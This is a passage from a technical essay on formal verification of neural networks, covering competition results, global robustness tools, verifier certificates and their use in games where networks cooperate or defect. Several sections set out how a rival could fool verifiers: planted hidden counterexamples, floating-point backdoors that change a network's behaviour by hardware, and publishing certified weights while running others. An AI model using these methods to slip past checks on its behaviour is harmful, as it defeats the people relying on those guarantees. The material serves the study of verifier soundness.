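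This suggests that, in a game between networks, a universal claim about one player's response may be provable if the description of the other player is a short list of numbers. However, a short description is also the easiest for a defector to imitate.

### Sentences

SafeNLP has two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers, and the small network classifies that list rather than the text itself. Each network has 128 ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters.

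To build a query, the proposers take a sentence and produce variants with the same meaning. They change characters and words, and have another language model rephrase the sentence. They then compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right label at every point in the box.

A proof guarantees the right label for every point in the box, including the variants that the proposers generated. Running the network on each variant would be enough to check those, so the proof adds only the guarantee for the other points. A new paraphrase is covered only if its embedding falls inside the box, and nobody has proved anything about where Sentence-BERT will put it. Some points in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence. Alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30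 numbers that may not match anything a user could type.

The same gap would appear if a player used a language model to summarise its counterpart's code as a short list of numbers, because a proof about the summaries would not cover the step from code to summary.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers in certified training measure their networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Kaulen's 60,000 queries covered six networks, with 10,000 test images each.

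| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

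At radius 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The shortfall is mostly due to the network's own errors. A better verifier could raise the figure to at most 36.83%, which assumes that every unsettled query is a true property. For at least 20% of the images, the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies an altered version that alpha-beta-CROWN found.

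At radius 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but these results don't show which network is more robust, because the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

In all, 2,994 queries timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to nearly 35 days of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's assessment that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training, since a guarantee is of little use if it takes too much computing to establish.

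Certified accuracy also depends on chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then gave alpha-beta-CROWN five minutes per query to prove local robustness around 100 images at a radius of 0.007. It proved robustness for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

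Training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs doesn't always work. Le and Cao split their test images into two halves and compared each network's results on them. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For photographs of frost on Mars, the connection was much weaker at some radii, with a correlation as low as 0.31. A proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier examined, and these results suggest a proof about one network is poor evidence about a retrained one, even one with the same layout, training data and accuracy.

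A certificate that a network is robust around one input is poor evidence about other inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that developers would like to verify a network around every relevant input, but no formal description of that set exists. They therefore use a collection of test inputs, which guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. The class of possible counterparts in a game raises the same problem.

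Test inputs can be far apart. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each test image in the standard handwritten digit dataset to its nearest neighbour. Even the closest pair differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a verifier proved robustness with radius 0.1 around every test image, no two of the certified boxes would touch. Most of the space between the boxes contains meaningless patterns, which hardly matter, but it also contains the other digits people might write.

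Checking inputs one at a time is slow as well. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier groups images that the network processes in similar ways and tries to prove robustness for a whole group at once. This cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5, but the result is still a list of local proofs.

### From 2017 to 2026

Speed has improved the most. In 2017, Reluplex took 110 hours to prove the rule about slow and distant aircraft for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including that rule for all 45 networks, in at most 116 seconds each. Many of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. Better hardware explains part of the speedup, but nnenum proved all 139 of the true properties on a machine with 64 processors and no GPU.

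Giving verifiers more time may not settle many more queries. Le and Cao observe that in the 2025 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled the vast majority of the queries it solved within the first five minutes. The total then levelled off, as expected if the number of cases doubles with each split.

The largest networks grew from 13,305 parameters in 2017 to 138 million in 2022, when VGGNet16 entered the competition, and have not grown since. The size table in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) has 20 benchmarks, and the 2026 table lists the same parameter counts for 19 of them. The new benchmarks whose sizes appear in the 2026 table have at most 1.7 million parameters. Proposers have an incentive to keep networks small, because a benchmark that no tool can solve doesn't help rank the tools.

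The competition has also added benchmarks. Its regular track had 12 in 2024, when eight teams took part. Kaulen and colleagues report 16 for 2025, and there were 24 in 2026. Input sets have changed less. The ACAS Xu rules already covered wide ranges of speeds and distances in 2017, and the proofs for image classifiers still cover small changes to individual images.

The claims have become somewhat stronger. The 2024 benchmarks did not include Cersyve, which covers a whole state space. The standard query format that year was so limited that some proposers had to add layers to their networks to express the property they wanted. A new format in 2026 allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one query. Four benchmarks in the second, extended track exist only in this format, and some of them compare two runs or two networks.

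## Properties that involve two inputs or two networks

Conditional cooperation and unexploitability are relational properties, because each compares the outputs of two networks. Most research on relational properties has been on global robustness, which compares two runs of the same network. The methods for comparing two runs also help with comparing two networks.

### Global robustness

Local robustness fixes one input and asks about its neighbours. Global robustness asks about all pairs of neighbours at once:

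for every x and y in the input space, if ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε, then N gives x and y the same label.

For a local query, a verifier can run the network on the given input, record the label, and then bound the outputs for neighbouring inputs. In a global query, both inputs, x and y, vary, and the label that y must match depends on x, so the verifier has to analyse two runs together.

Taken literally, no useful classifier has this property. If someone gradually turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label has to change somewhere, and there are inputs on either side of that point that are as close together as one likes. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore require the labels to match only where the network is confident. They measure confidence with softmax, which turns the label scores into positive numbers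 that add up to 1. The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. For inputs x and y within ε of each other and a threshold τ, they study two conditions:

- **Asymmetric:** if conf(x) > τ, then x and y get the same label.
- **Symmetric:** if conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, then x and y get the same label.

Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and after a tiny change it is 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. With τ = 0.8, this breaks the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. The symmetric condition is enough for a user who rejects every answer below 80% confidence.

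### Tracking two runs and their difference

Bounding two runs separately and then subtracting gives loose bounds on their difference, even with zonotopes, which are a better tool than intervals. A zonotope represents each value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5a. If two values share a variable, subtracting one from the other cancels some or all of it. But each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for the approximation error, and these variables don't cancel when the runs are bounded separately, because each run has its own.

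Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with two identical copies of a network with two ReLU units. The copies always give the same output on the same input, but subtracting their zonotopes shows only that the outputs differ by at most 1.

Their verifier, TwoSafe, avoids this by tracking both runs and the difference between them at every unit. In an affine layer, the biases cancel and the weights multiply the difference. If the difference entering a ReLU is zero, the difference leaving it is also zero, even if the unit is unstable. Tracking the difference this way gives exactly zero for the two identical copies.

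The pair of inputs needs a careful description too. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Writing x = 0.5 + 0.5a and y = x + 0.1b would let y reach 1.1, which is outside the range. TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The difference is then 0.05(b − c), which is never more than 0.1 in size, and the formulas cover exactly the permitted pairs.

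If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a, b or c. Splitting a gives one case with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1. The overlap covers pairs near the middle, such as 0.49 and 0.51. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and checking each half would be unsound because it would miss those pairs.

For each pair of different labels, TwoSafe uses linear programming at the output to check whether the first run could confidently give one label while the second gives the other. Softmax isn't linear, so TwoSafe replaces the condition that confidence exceeds τ with a weaker linear one, that the top score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). This threshold is 0.4 for τ = 0.6 and 4.6 for τ = 0.99. If none of the linear programs has a solution, the property holds.

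### How far TwoSafe reaches

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with a limit of two hours per query. The Law network predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, LHC classifies particles at CERN, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensor readings. The fourth is an ACAS Xu network. The table shows selected results. Times are in seconds and are for a proof unless marked otherwise.

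| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 | 146 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | 11 (counterexample) |
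| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 |

TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 12 of the 20 settings. It proved the symmetric property in 15 and refuted it in one. The previous tool, which gives Marabou two copies of the network, had only handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. In this comparison, it gave correct answers only for the Law network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples because its softmax approximation can be off by as much as 0.40 with five labels.

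TwoSafe has proved global robustness for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50. The HAR proofs cover the entire range of all 561 sensor inputs, and TwoSafe needed no splits for them. Ordinary verification rarely proves a property over the whole of an input space with many dimensions. The HAR network was probably easier to verify because its developers trained it with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

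The ACAS Xu proofs are less impressive than the size of the network suggests, because they cover only a small part of the input space. On a scale from −1 to 1, two of the five inputs ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 and the other three varied by 0.08 or less. TwoSafe still needed 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6. The proofs may also be vacuous, since the property holds trivially if the network's confidence never exceeds τ in the region. TwoSafe's quick check found no ACAS Xu input with confidence above τ, though it found such inputs for the other three networks.

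### Splitting on differences

A network that controls a machine outputs a number, such as how hard to brake, instead of a label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* defines such a network as globally robust if, for any two inputs in a given box that differ by at most ε, the chosen output differs by at most δ. This definition needs no confidence condition, because a number can change gradually, while a label can only switch from one class to another.

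The paper's verifier, SABRE, also tracks the difference between two runs at each unit, but it splits the problem differently. Let d be the difference between the two numbers entering a ReLU, and D the difference between the two numbers leaving it. If d lies between −1 and 1, the usual straight-line bounds are

(d − 1)/2 ≤ D ≤ (d + 1)/2.

At d = 0, these bounds allow D to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although D must be zero there. SABRE splits the problem into two cases by the sign of d. If d is positive or zero, D lies between 0 and d, and if d is negative, D lies between d and 0. Both sets of bounds force D to be zero at d = 0.

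Ordinary branch and bound would instead fix one unit as on or off in one of the runs. In a small example from the paper, this bounds the final difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference bounds it between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound.

The evaluation covered 817 problems about ACAS Xu networks and classifiers of digits, small photographs and traffic signs. SABRE solved more of them, and in less time, than methods that split on individual units. It also did better than a version that picked differences at random. Unlike a complete verifier, SABRE may fail to settle a problem even with unlimited time, because knowing the sign of d still leaves a range of possible values for D, whereas knowing that a unit is on or off leaves nothing to approximate.

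### Comparing two networks

Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe on VeryDiff, a tool that checks whether two networks are equivalent. Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same label to every input in the set or, in a stricter version, if their outputs for each input are within some small distance of each other. A developer who has removed some of a network's weights to make it faster might want a proof that the smaller network is equivalent to the original.

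The difference now has two sources. Let x and y be the values entering a layer in the two networks, with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂. After the affine step, the difference is

W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others come from the changes to this layer. If the changes are small, the bounds stay tight. But reordering one network's units can make W₁ − W₂ large even though the two networks compute the same function. The units would then have to be matched up again for the method to work well.

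Equivalence checking could make CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, less brittle. Suppose each player's program includes a network that decides how to carry out its side of the cooperation. The program could accept any network provably equivalent to its own but require the rest of the counterpart's code to be identical. A player could then compress its network without losing the other's cooperation.

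### Writing relational queries

Until 2026, the standard query format for VNN-COMP was VNN-LIB 1.0, which assumes one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, people had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies. It also means the verified file isn't the one people run.

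A query in the new format first declares one or more networks and names their inputs and outputs. A declaration can mark a network as equal to an earlier one, which gives a second run of the same network. It can also mark the network as isomorphic to an earlier one, meaning that the two have the same structure. The rest of the query lists conditions on the named values. These can use addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or", and can refer to values in hidden layers.

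The conditions describe a counterexample to the property. To check that a network's output never falls when its input rises, a user declares two runs of the network and specifies that the second has a larger input and a smaller output. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the property holds.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind, both based on ACAS Xu, with 50 queries each and about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

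| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

The competition report doesn't describe either benchmark. Judging by their names, the isomorphic queries presumably compare networks with the same structure, and the monotonic ones check whether an output moves in one direction as an input rises. All 50 monotonic properties were false, so that benchmark tested only how well verifiers find counterexamples.

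The 46 isomorphic proofs are better evidence that verifiers can handle two networks at once. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge without knowing how wide the input sets were or how much the networks differed. A proof is much easier when the two networks are nearly the same, and two players' networks may not be.

### Two players in the same situation

Conditional cooperation with one fixed counterpart fits this format. Suppose player 1 submits a network f and player 2 submits g. Both networks receive the same description x of the situation, such as the state of a shared computing cluster, and each cooperates if its output is at least 0. Player 1 wants f to cooperate in every situation where g does. The query is:

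is there an x in the given set with g(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) < 0?

If the verifier proves that there isn't, f satisfies conditional cooperation towards g in every situation in the set. This is a stronger result than a point statement, which covers one situation. A small example shows why the verifier has to consider the two networks together. For x between −1 and 1, let

g(x) = x − 0.5 and f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.2.

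Taken separately, g ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 and f ranges from −0.2 to 0.8. These ranges can't rule out a violation, since they allow g to be 0.1 while f is −0.1. Both ranges are already exact, so tightening them isn't an option. They are insufficient because they don't capture the fact that both outputs come from the same x.

The difference between the outputs is

f(x) − g(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.3.

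ReLU(x) is never less than x, so the difference is at least 0.3. Therefore f(x) is at least 0.3 wherever g(x) is at least 0, which proves the property without any splits.

A verifier could find the same bound with the multipliers of β-CROWN. The verifier would treat g(x) ≥ 0 as a condition on the case, just as it would the condition that a ReLU is on. Bounding the ReLU from below by the line with slope 1 gives f(x) ≥ x − 0.2. Subtracting g(x), with a multiplier of 1, gives (x − 0.2) − (x − 0.5) = 0.3, so f(x) ≥ 0.3 whenever g(x) ≥ 0.

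Swapping the roles of f and g gives the query for unexploitability: is there an x with f(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) < 0? This time x = 0.3 is a counterexample, because f outputs 0.1 and cooperates while g outputs −0.2 and defects. The same happens whenever 0.2 ≤ x < 0.5.

Existing verifiers can handle such queries for small networks. Two networks the size of ACAS Xu have 600 ReLUs in total, and the isomorphic benchmark suggests that verifiers can handle this size in at least some cases. Even the old format could express the query if f and g were merged into one network with two outputs.

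### From one counterpart to all of them

A proof about f and g no longer applies if player 2 replaces g. In the example, player 2 could submit a network that always outputs −1. Since f's only input is x, f would still cooperate whenever x is at least 0.2.

As long as f sees only the situation, a cooperator and a defector look the same to it, so it can't satisfy both conditions against every counterpart. It has to read a description of g as well, and the query becomes:

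is there a network g in the class, and an x, with g(x) ≥ 0 and f(x, e(g)) < 0?

In all the queries so far, the weights have been constants, so each affine layer computes a linear expression of its inputs. Here the verifier must treat the weights of g as variables, along with x. The affine layers then multiply variables by variables, so the expressions are no longer linear.

Suppose that, as in the ladder of claims about A and B, B makes one choice after reading a fixed list e(A). If B has no hidden layer, its output is a weighted sum of constants, which is linear in B's weights. The claim "for every B in this box of weights, if B cooperates, then A cooperates" is then an ordinary query about A. The difficulty begins when B has one hidden layer, because its second set of weights multiplies outputs that depend on the first set, and the query then contains products of unknowns.

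Splitting on ReLUs doesn't remove these products. Even with every unit fixed as on or off, the output is a polynomial in the weights whose degree can be as high as the number of layers, so linear programming can't decide each case exactly. Verifiers can bound the products with linear functions, but only approximately. Transformers, which are already hard to verify, also multiply computed values by each other.

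A single variable weight is enough to show the loss of precision. Let g(x) = wx − 0.5, with f as before and w unknown. If w is between 0.7 and 1.3, then wx differs from x by at most 0.3, so g(x) is at most x − 0.2. Wherever g cooperates, x is at least 0.2, so f cooperates too. This argument does not work for any wider range centred on 1, even though the property is true for every w from −0.5 to 2.5. The property is false at w = 3, where x = 0.18 gives g(x) = 0.04 and f(x) = −0.02.

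A verifier could recover the lost precision by splitting the range of w into pieces, but each additional weight adds a dimension to split, and even an ACAS Xu network has thousands of weights.

### Small changes to the weights

Some verifiers already treat weights as variables, but only within narrow limits. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV3, the latest version of the verifier NNV, handles weight perturbations, and they cite Zubair and colleagues (2025, 2026) for the method. NNV usually calculates the set of outputs a network can reach from a set of inputs, and the method extends this to networks whose weights may vary. This is useful if, for example, a chip stores the weights imprecisely. None of the 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track varies the weights, so its results don't measure how large a perturbation different tools can handle.

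Small changes to the weights add up. In an ACAS Xu network, each unit after the first hidden layer has 50 incoming weights. If all 50 incoming values are 1, changing every weight by 0.01 can shift the unit's input by 0.5. In the next layer, both the incoming values and the weights have changed, so the bounds widen with depth.

Suppose a verifier could nevertheless prove a cooperation condition for every counterpart whose weights are all within 0.01 of those of one ACAS Xu network. These counterparts would form a box containing about 10⁻²⁶⁶¹⁰ of the volume of all networks with the same layout and weights between −1 and 1. Most of the remaining volume consists of networks that nobody would train, so this fraction exaggerates how little the proof would cover. But the box would still exclude networks that matter, including most of those another developer might train for the same task. It would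 even exclude nearly all reorderings of the original network's hidden units, unless many units had almost identical weights.

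## Whether a rival could rely on the certificate

FairBot cooperates after finding a proof in a formal system it trusts, so it never has to rely on its counterpart's claims. A verifier usually returns only a verdict, such as "the property holds", without the reasoning behind it. That may be enough for developers checking their own networks, because a false verdict would hurt them. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains from a false proof that its network will cooperate, since defecting against a cooperator scores 3 instead of 2.

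Suppose player 2 submits a network and claims that a verifier has proved that it cooperates throughout some set of situations. Player 1 could rerun the verifier on the same weights and catch a lie about the verdict. But player 2 may have built the network to exploit a flaw in the verifier. Many verifiers are public, so player 2 can try different networks until a verifier wrongly certifies one. A low error rate on ordinary benchmarks therefore gives player 1 little assurance, because player 2 needs only one error.

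### Wrong verdicts at the competition

Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |

The category includes both false proofs and unsupported refutations. A false proof is detected when another tool produces a valid counterexample. An unsupported refutation is a claim that the property is false, with no counterexample or with one that fails when the organisers run the network on it, though the claim may still be correct. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. On a benchmark about wear in aircraft equipment, Agate received 17 penalties and other tools refuted exactly 17 properties,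 so its verdicts there were probably correct.

False proofs are more dangerous to a rival than false counterexamples, because the rival can test a counterexample but not an unsupported claim of proof. The totals don't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors or nnenum's 58 were false proofs. They may also leave out some false proofs, because one is counted only if a tool finds a counterexample.

### Hidden counterexamples

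*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023. Marabou reported proofs for every query in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen in advance. For each query, they picked a random input and planted a second point near the edge of the box around it. Training then pursued two goals:

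- The network should give the wrong label at the planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier to find.
- It should give the right label at other points in the box. An attack searched for wrongly labelled inputs, and training corrected the network on them. Each round also reused attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, since correcting one point often spoiled another.

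The team then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every query where an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label in the two networks where the team measured this distance.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified 10 of the 206 false properties when they split on units. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

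Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed because they calculate bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library that mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. The library treated the step from one patch to the next as equal to the patch width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

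Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA too, so a player who ran all three tools could repeat the same faulty calculation three times.

Player 2 could use the same training method to build a network that cooperates in every situation except one. Ordinary testing would probably miss the exception. A sound verifier would never certify the network, but one with a bug that hid the exception might. To profit, player 2 would also have to bring about that one situation.

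Benchmarks like this one can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. They also work best if developers don't know the answers, so Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary queries. Kaulen and colleagues, however, state that every property is false in the version they describe for the 2025 competition.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a property of an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

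A player could exploit this difference. Suppose player 2's network calculates d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right and outputs d − 0.5, where a positive output means cooperation. The output is 0.5 with real numbers, so the network cooperates, but −0.5 in 32-bit arithmetic, so it defects. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic would report that the network always cooperates, which is true with real numbers but false when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

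Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks of this kind. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that detects how the computer does its arithmetic. In some environments this neuron triggers a backdoor that makes the classifier mislabel images. Two of their five networks respond to the precision of the arithmetic, and each labels 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

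The other three depend on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On the same graphics processor and library, one network labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN on different processors and at different precisions. They used each configuration to try to prove local robustness around each of 100 images. A verifier that covered every way of running the network should have proved none of these properties, because the backdoor can change the label. Every configuration missed a precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. All of them detected the easiest order backdoor, whose possible outputs happen to fall within the intervals that a verifier calculates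 in the usual order.

The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments where the team ran it. Szász and colleagues still treat it as evidence against the verifiers, because nobody can easily list every order in which a complex system might add numbers. The precision backdoors do activate in practice, so the general result doesn't depend on whether the hardest one counts.

If the environment is deterministic and everyone knows its details, the verifier can compute interval bounds that hold for the deployed network by performing the additions in the same order and with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

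A game between networks would therefore have to specify the exact hardware and software that determine the players' moves. This applies to point statements too, because player 2's network may make a different move when player 1 tests it on a different computer.

VNN-COMP had to make a similar choice. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers calculated the output with fixed versions of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earned full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The 2026 rules make results reproducible, but borderline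 cases still depend on how a particular program rounds.

### What a Marabou certificate contains

A certificate lets a rival check the reasoning instead of trusting the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving them correct is usually infeasible, while a program that only checks certificates can be much simpler. Only the checker then needs a proof of correctness.

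The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 shows what goes into a certificate. The property is that f(x) is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Let a be the first unit's output and b the second's. A counterexample would need a − b + 0.1 ≤ 0. The certificate splits on the second unit:

- **If the unit is on,** b = x. The first unit's output is at least its input, so a ≥ x + 0.5. Therefore a − b + 0.1 ≥ 0.6, which contradicts the condition for a counterexample.
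- **If the unit is off,** b = 0. Since a ≥ 0, a − b + 0.1 ≥ 0.1, which is again a contradiction.

The certificate records these cases and the multipliers that produce each contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker confirms that each split covers both possibilities, then redoes the arithmetic for every final case.

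*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. On ACAS Xu queries, producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually considerably faster than answering the original query.

Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou, so a rival might not trust it. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present another checker. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which they used to prove that the checking is correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that could save time by accepting parts of a certificate unchecked. That option is unsafe against a rival, who could put an error in an unchecked part.

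Certificate size is the main practical problem. A verifier derives many intermediate results during its search, and the certificate must justify them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that much of this material is unnecessary. Its best method reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that producing certificates can also slow the verifier down, because it has to switch off optimisations that the certificate format can't express.

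### Certificates that list only the cases

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer take a different approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Their certificates list the cases but not the multipliers. In their example, a network has four hidden units and the verifier needs four cases:

1. Unit 4 is off.
2. Unit 4 is on and unit 2 is off.
3. Units 4, 2 and 1 are on.
4. Units 4 and 2 are on and unit 1 is off.

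The first case alone covers eight of the 16 on/off combinations of the units. The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases cover every combination. It then writes each case as a set of linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that could still be on or off, and uses Gurobi to check whether the constraints have a solution. If no case has a solution, the property holds.

This format suits any verifier that splits on units, and Duong and colleagues adapted both NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN to produce it. They tested 400 true local robustness properties on 16 networks, with 1,000 seconds to verify each property and check its certificate. They compared NeuralSAT and APTPchecker with Marabou and its checker:

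| | Marabou | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the certificate | cases and multipliers | cases only |
| Work for each case | multiplication and addition | solving an optimisation problem |
| Other software to trust | none | Gurobi |
| Fully connected networks, out of 200 | 69 | 186 |
| Convolutional networks, out of 200 | 1 | 177 |
| Total, out of 400 | 70 | 363 |

The gap comes from the verifiers as well as the checkers, because Marabou must find a proof before it can produce a certificate. NeuralSAT's best configuration needed an average of 95 cases per certificate, and alpha-beta-CROWN's needed 230, though its cases were easier to check.

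The largest of the 16 networks has 1.7 million parameters. Certificates for at least 11 of its 25 properties passed, since only 14 properties failed across all the fully connected networks. VGGNet16 is about 80 times larger, and verifiers have reported proofs about it, but without certificates of this kind. APTPchecker doesn't yet support transformers or residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

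APTPchecker has only about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. But the checker's answer also depends on Gurobi, a much larger, closed-source program. Such solvers make rounding errors that an opponent can exploit. Szász and colleagues tested an older network with a backdoor designed to exploit these errors, and three of the verifiers they tested missed it. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors, but an opponent could look for a network for which they all give the wrong answer.

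FairBot could use a certificate with exact multipliers more directly than a list of cases, because each step is ordinary arithmetic that its proof system can reproduce. To turn a list of cases into such a proof, someone must find multipliers for each case, splitting cases further where necessary until multipliers exist. Either proof would be about the idealised network unless its constraints also describe the rounding.

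### Whether the certified weights are the ones running

In program equilibrium, a computer runs the programs that the players submit. But if each player runs its own network on its own servers, player 2 can publish certified weights and use different ones. The certificate would still be valid for the published weights, but player 1 could not rely on it to predict player 2's move.

A cryptographic commitment can prevent this substitution. Player 2 publishes a short code calculated from the weights, for which finding a second set of weights with the same code is infeasible. When the network makes its move, player 2 also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. The input x and the output y are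 public, while the weights θ stay secret. The proof shows that

f_θ(x) − y = 0,

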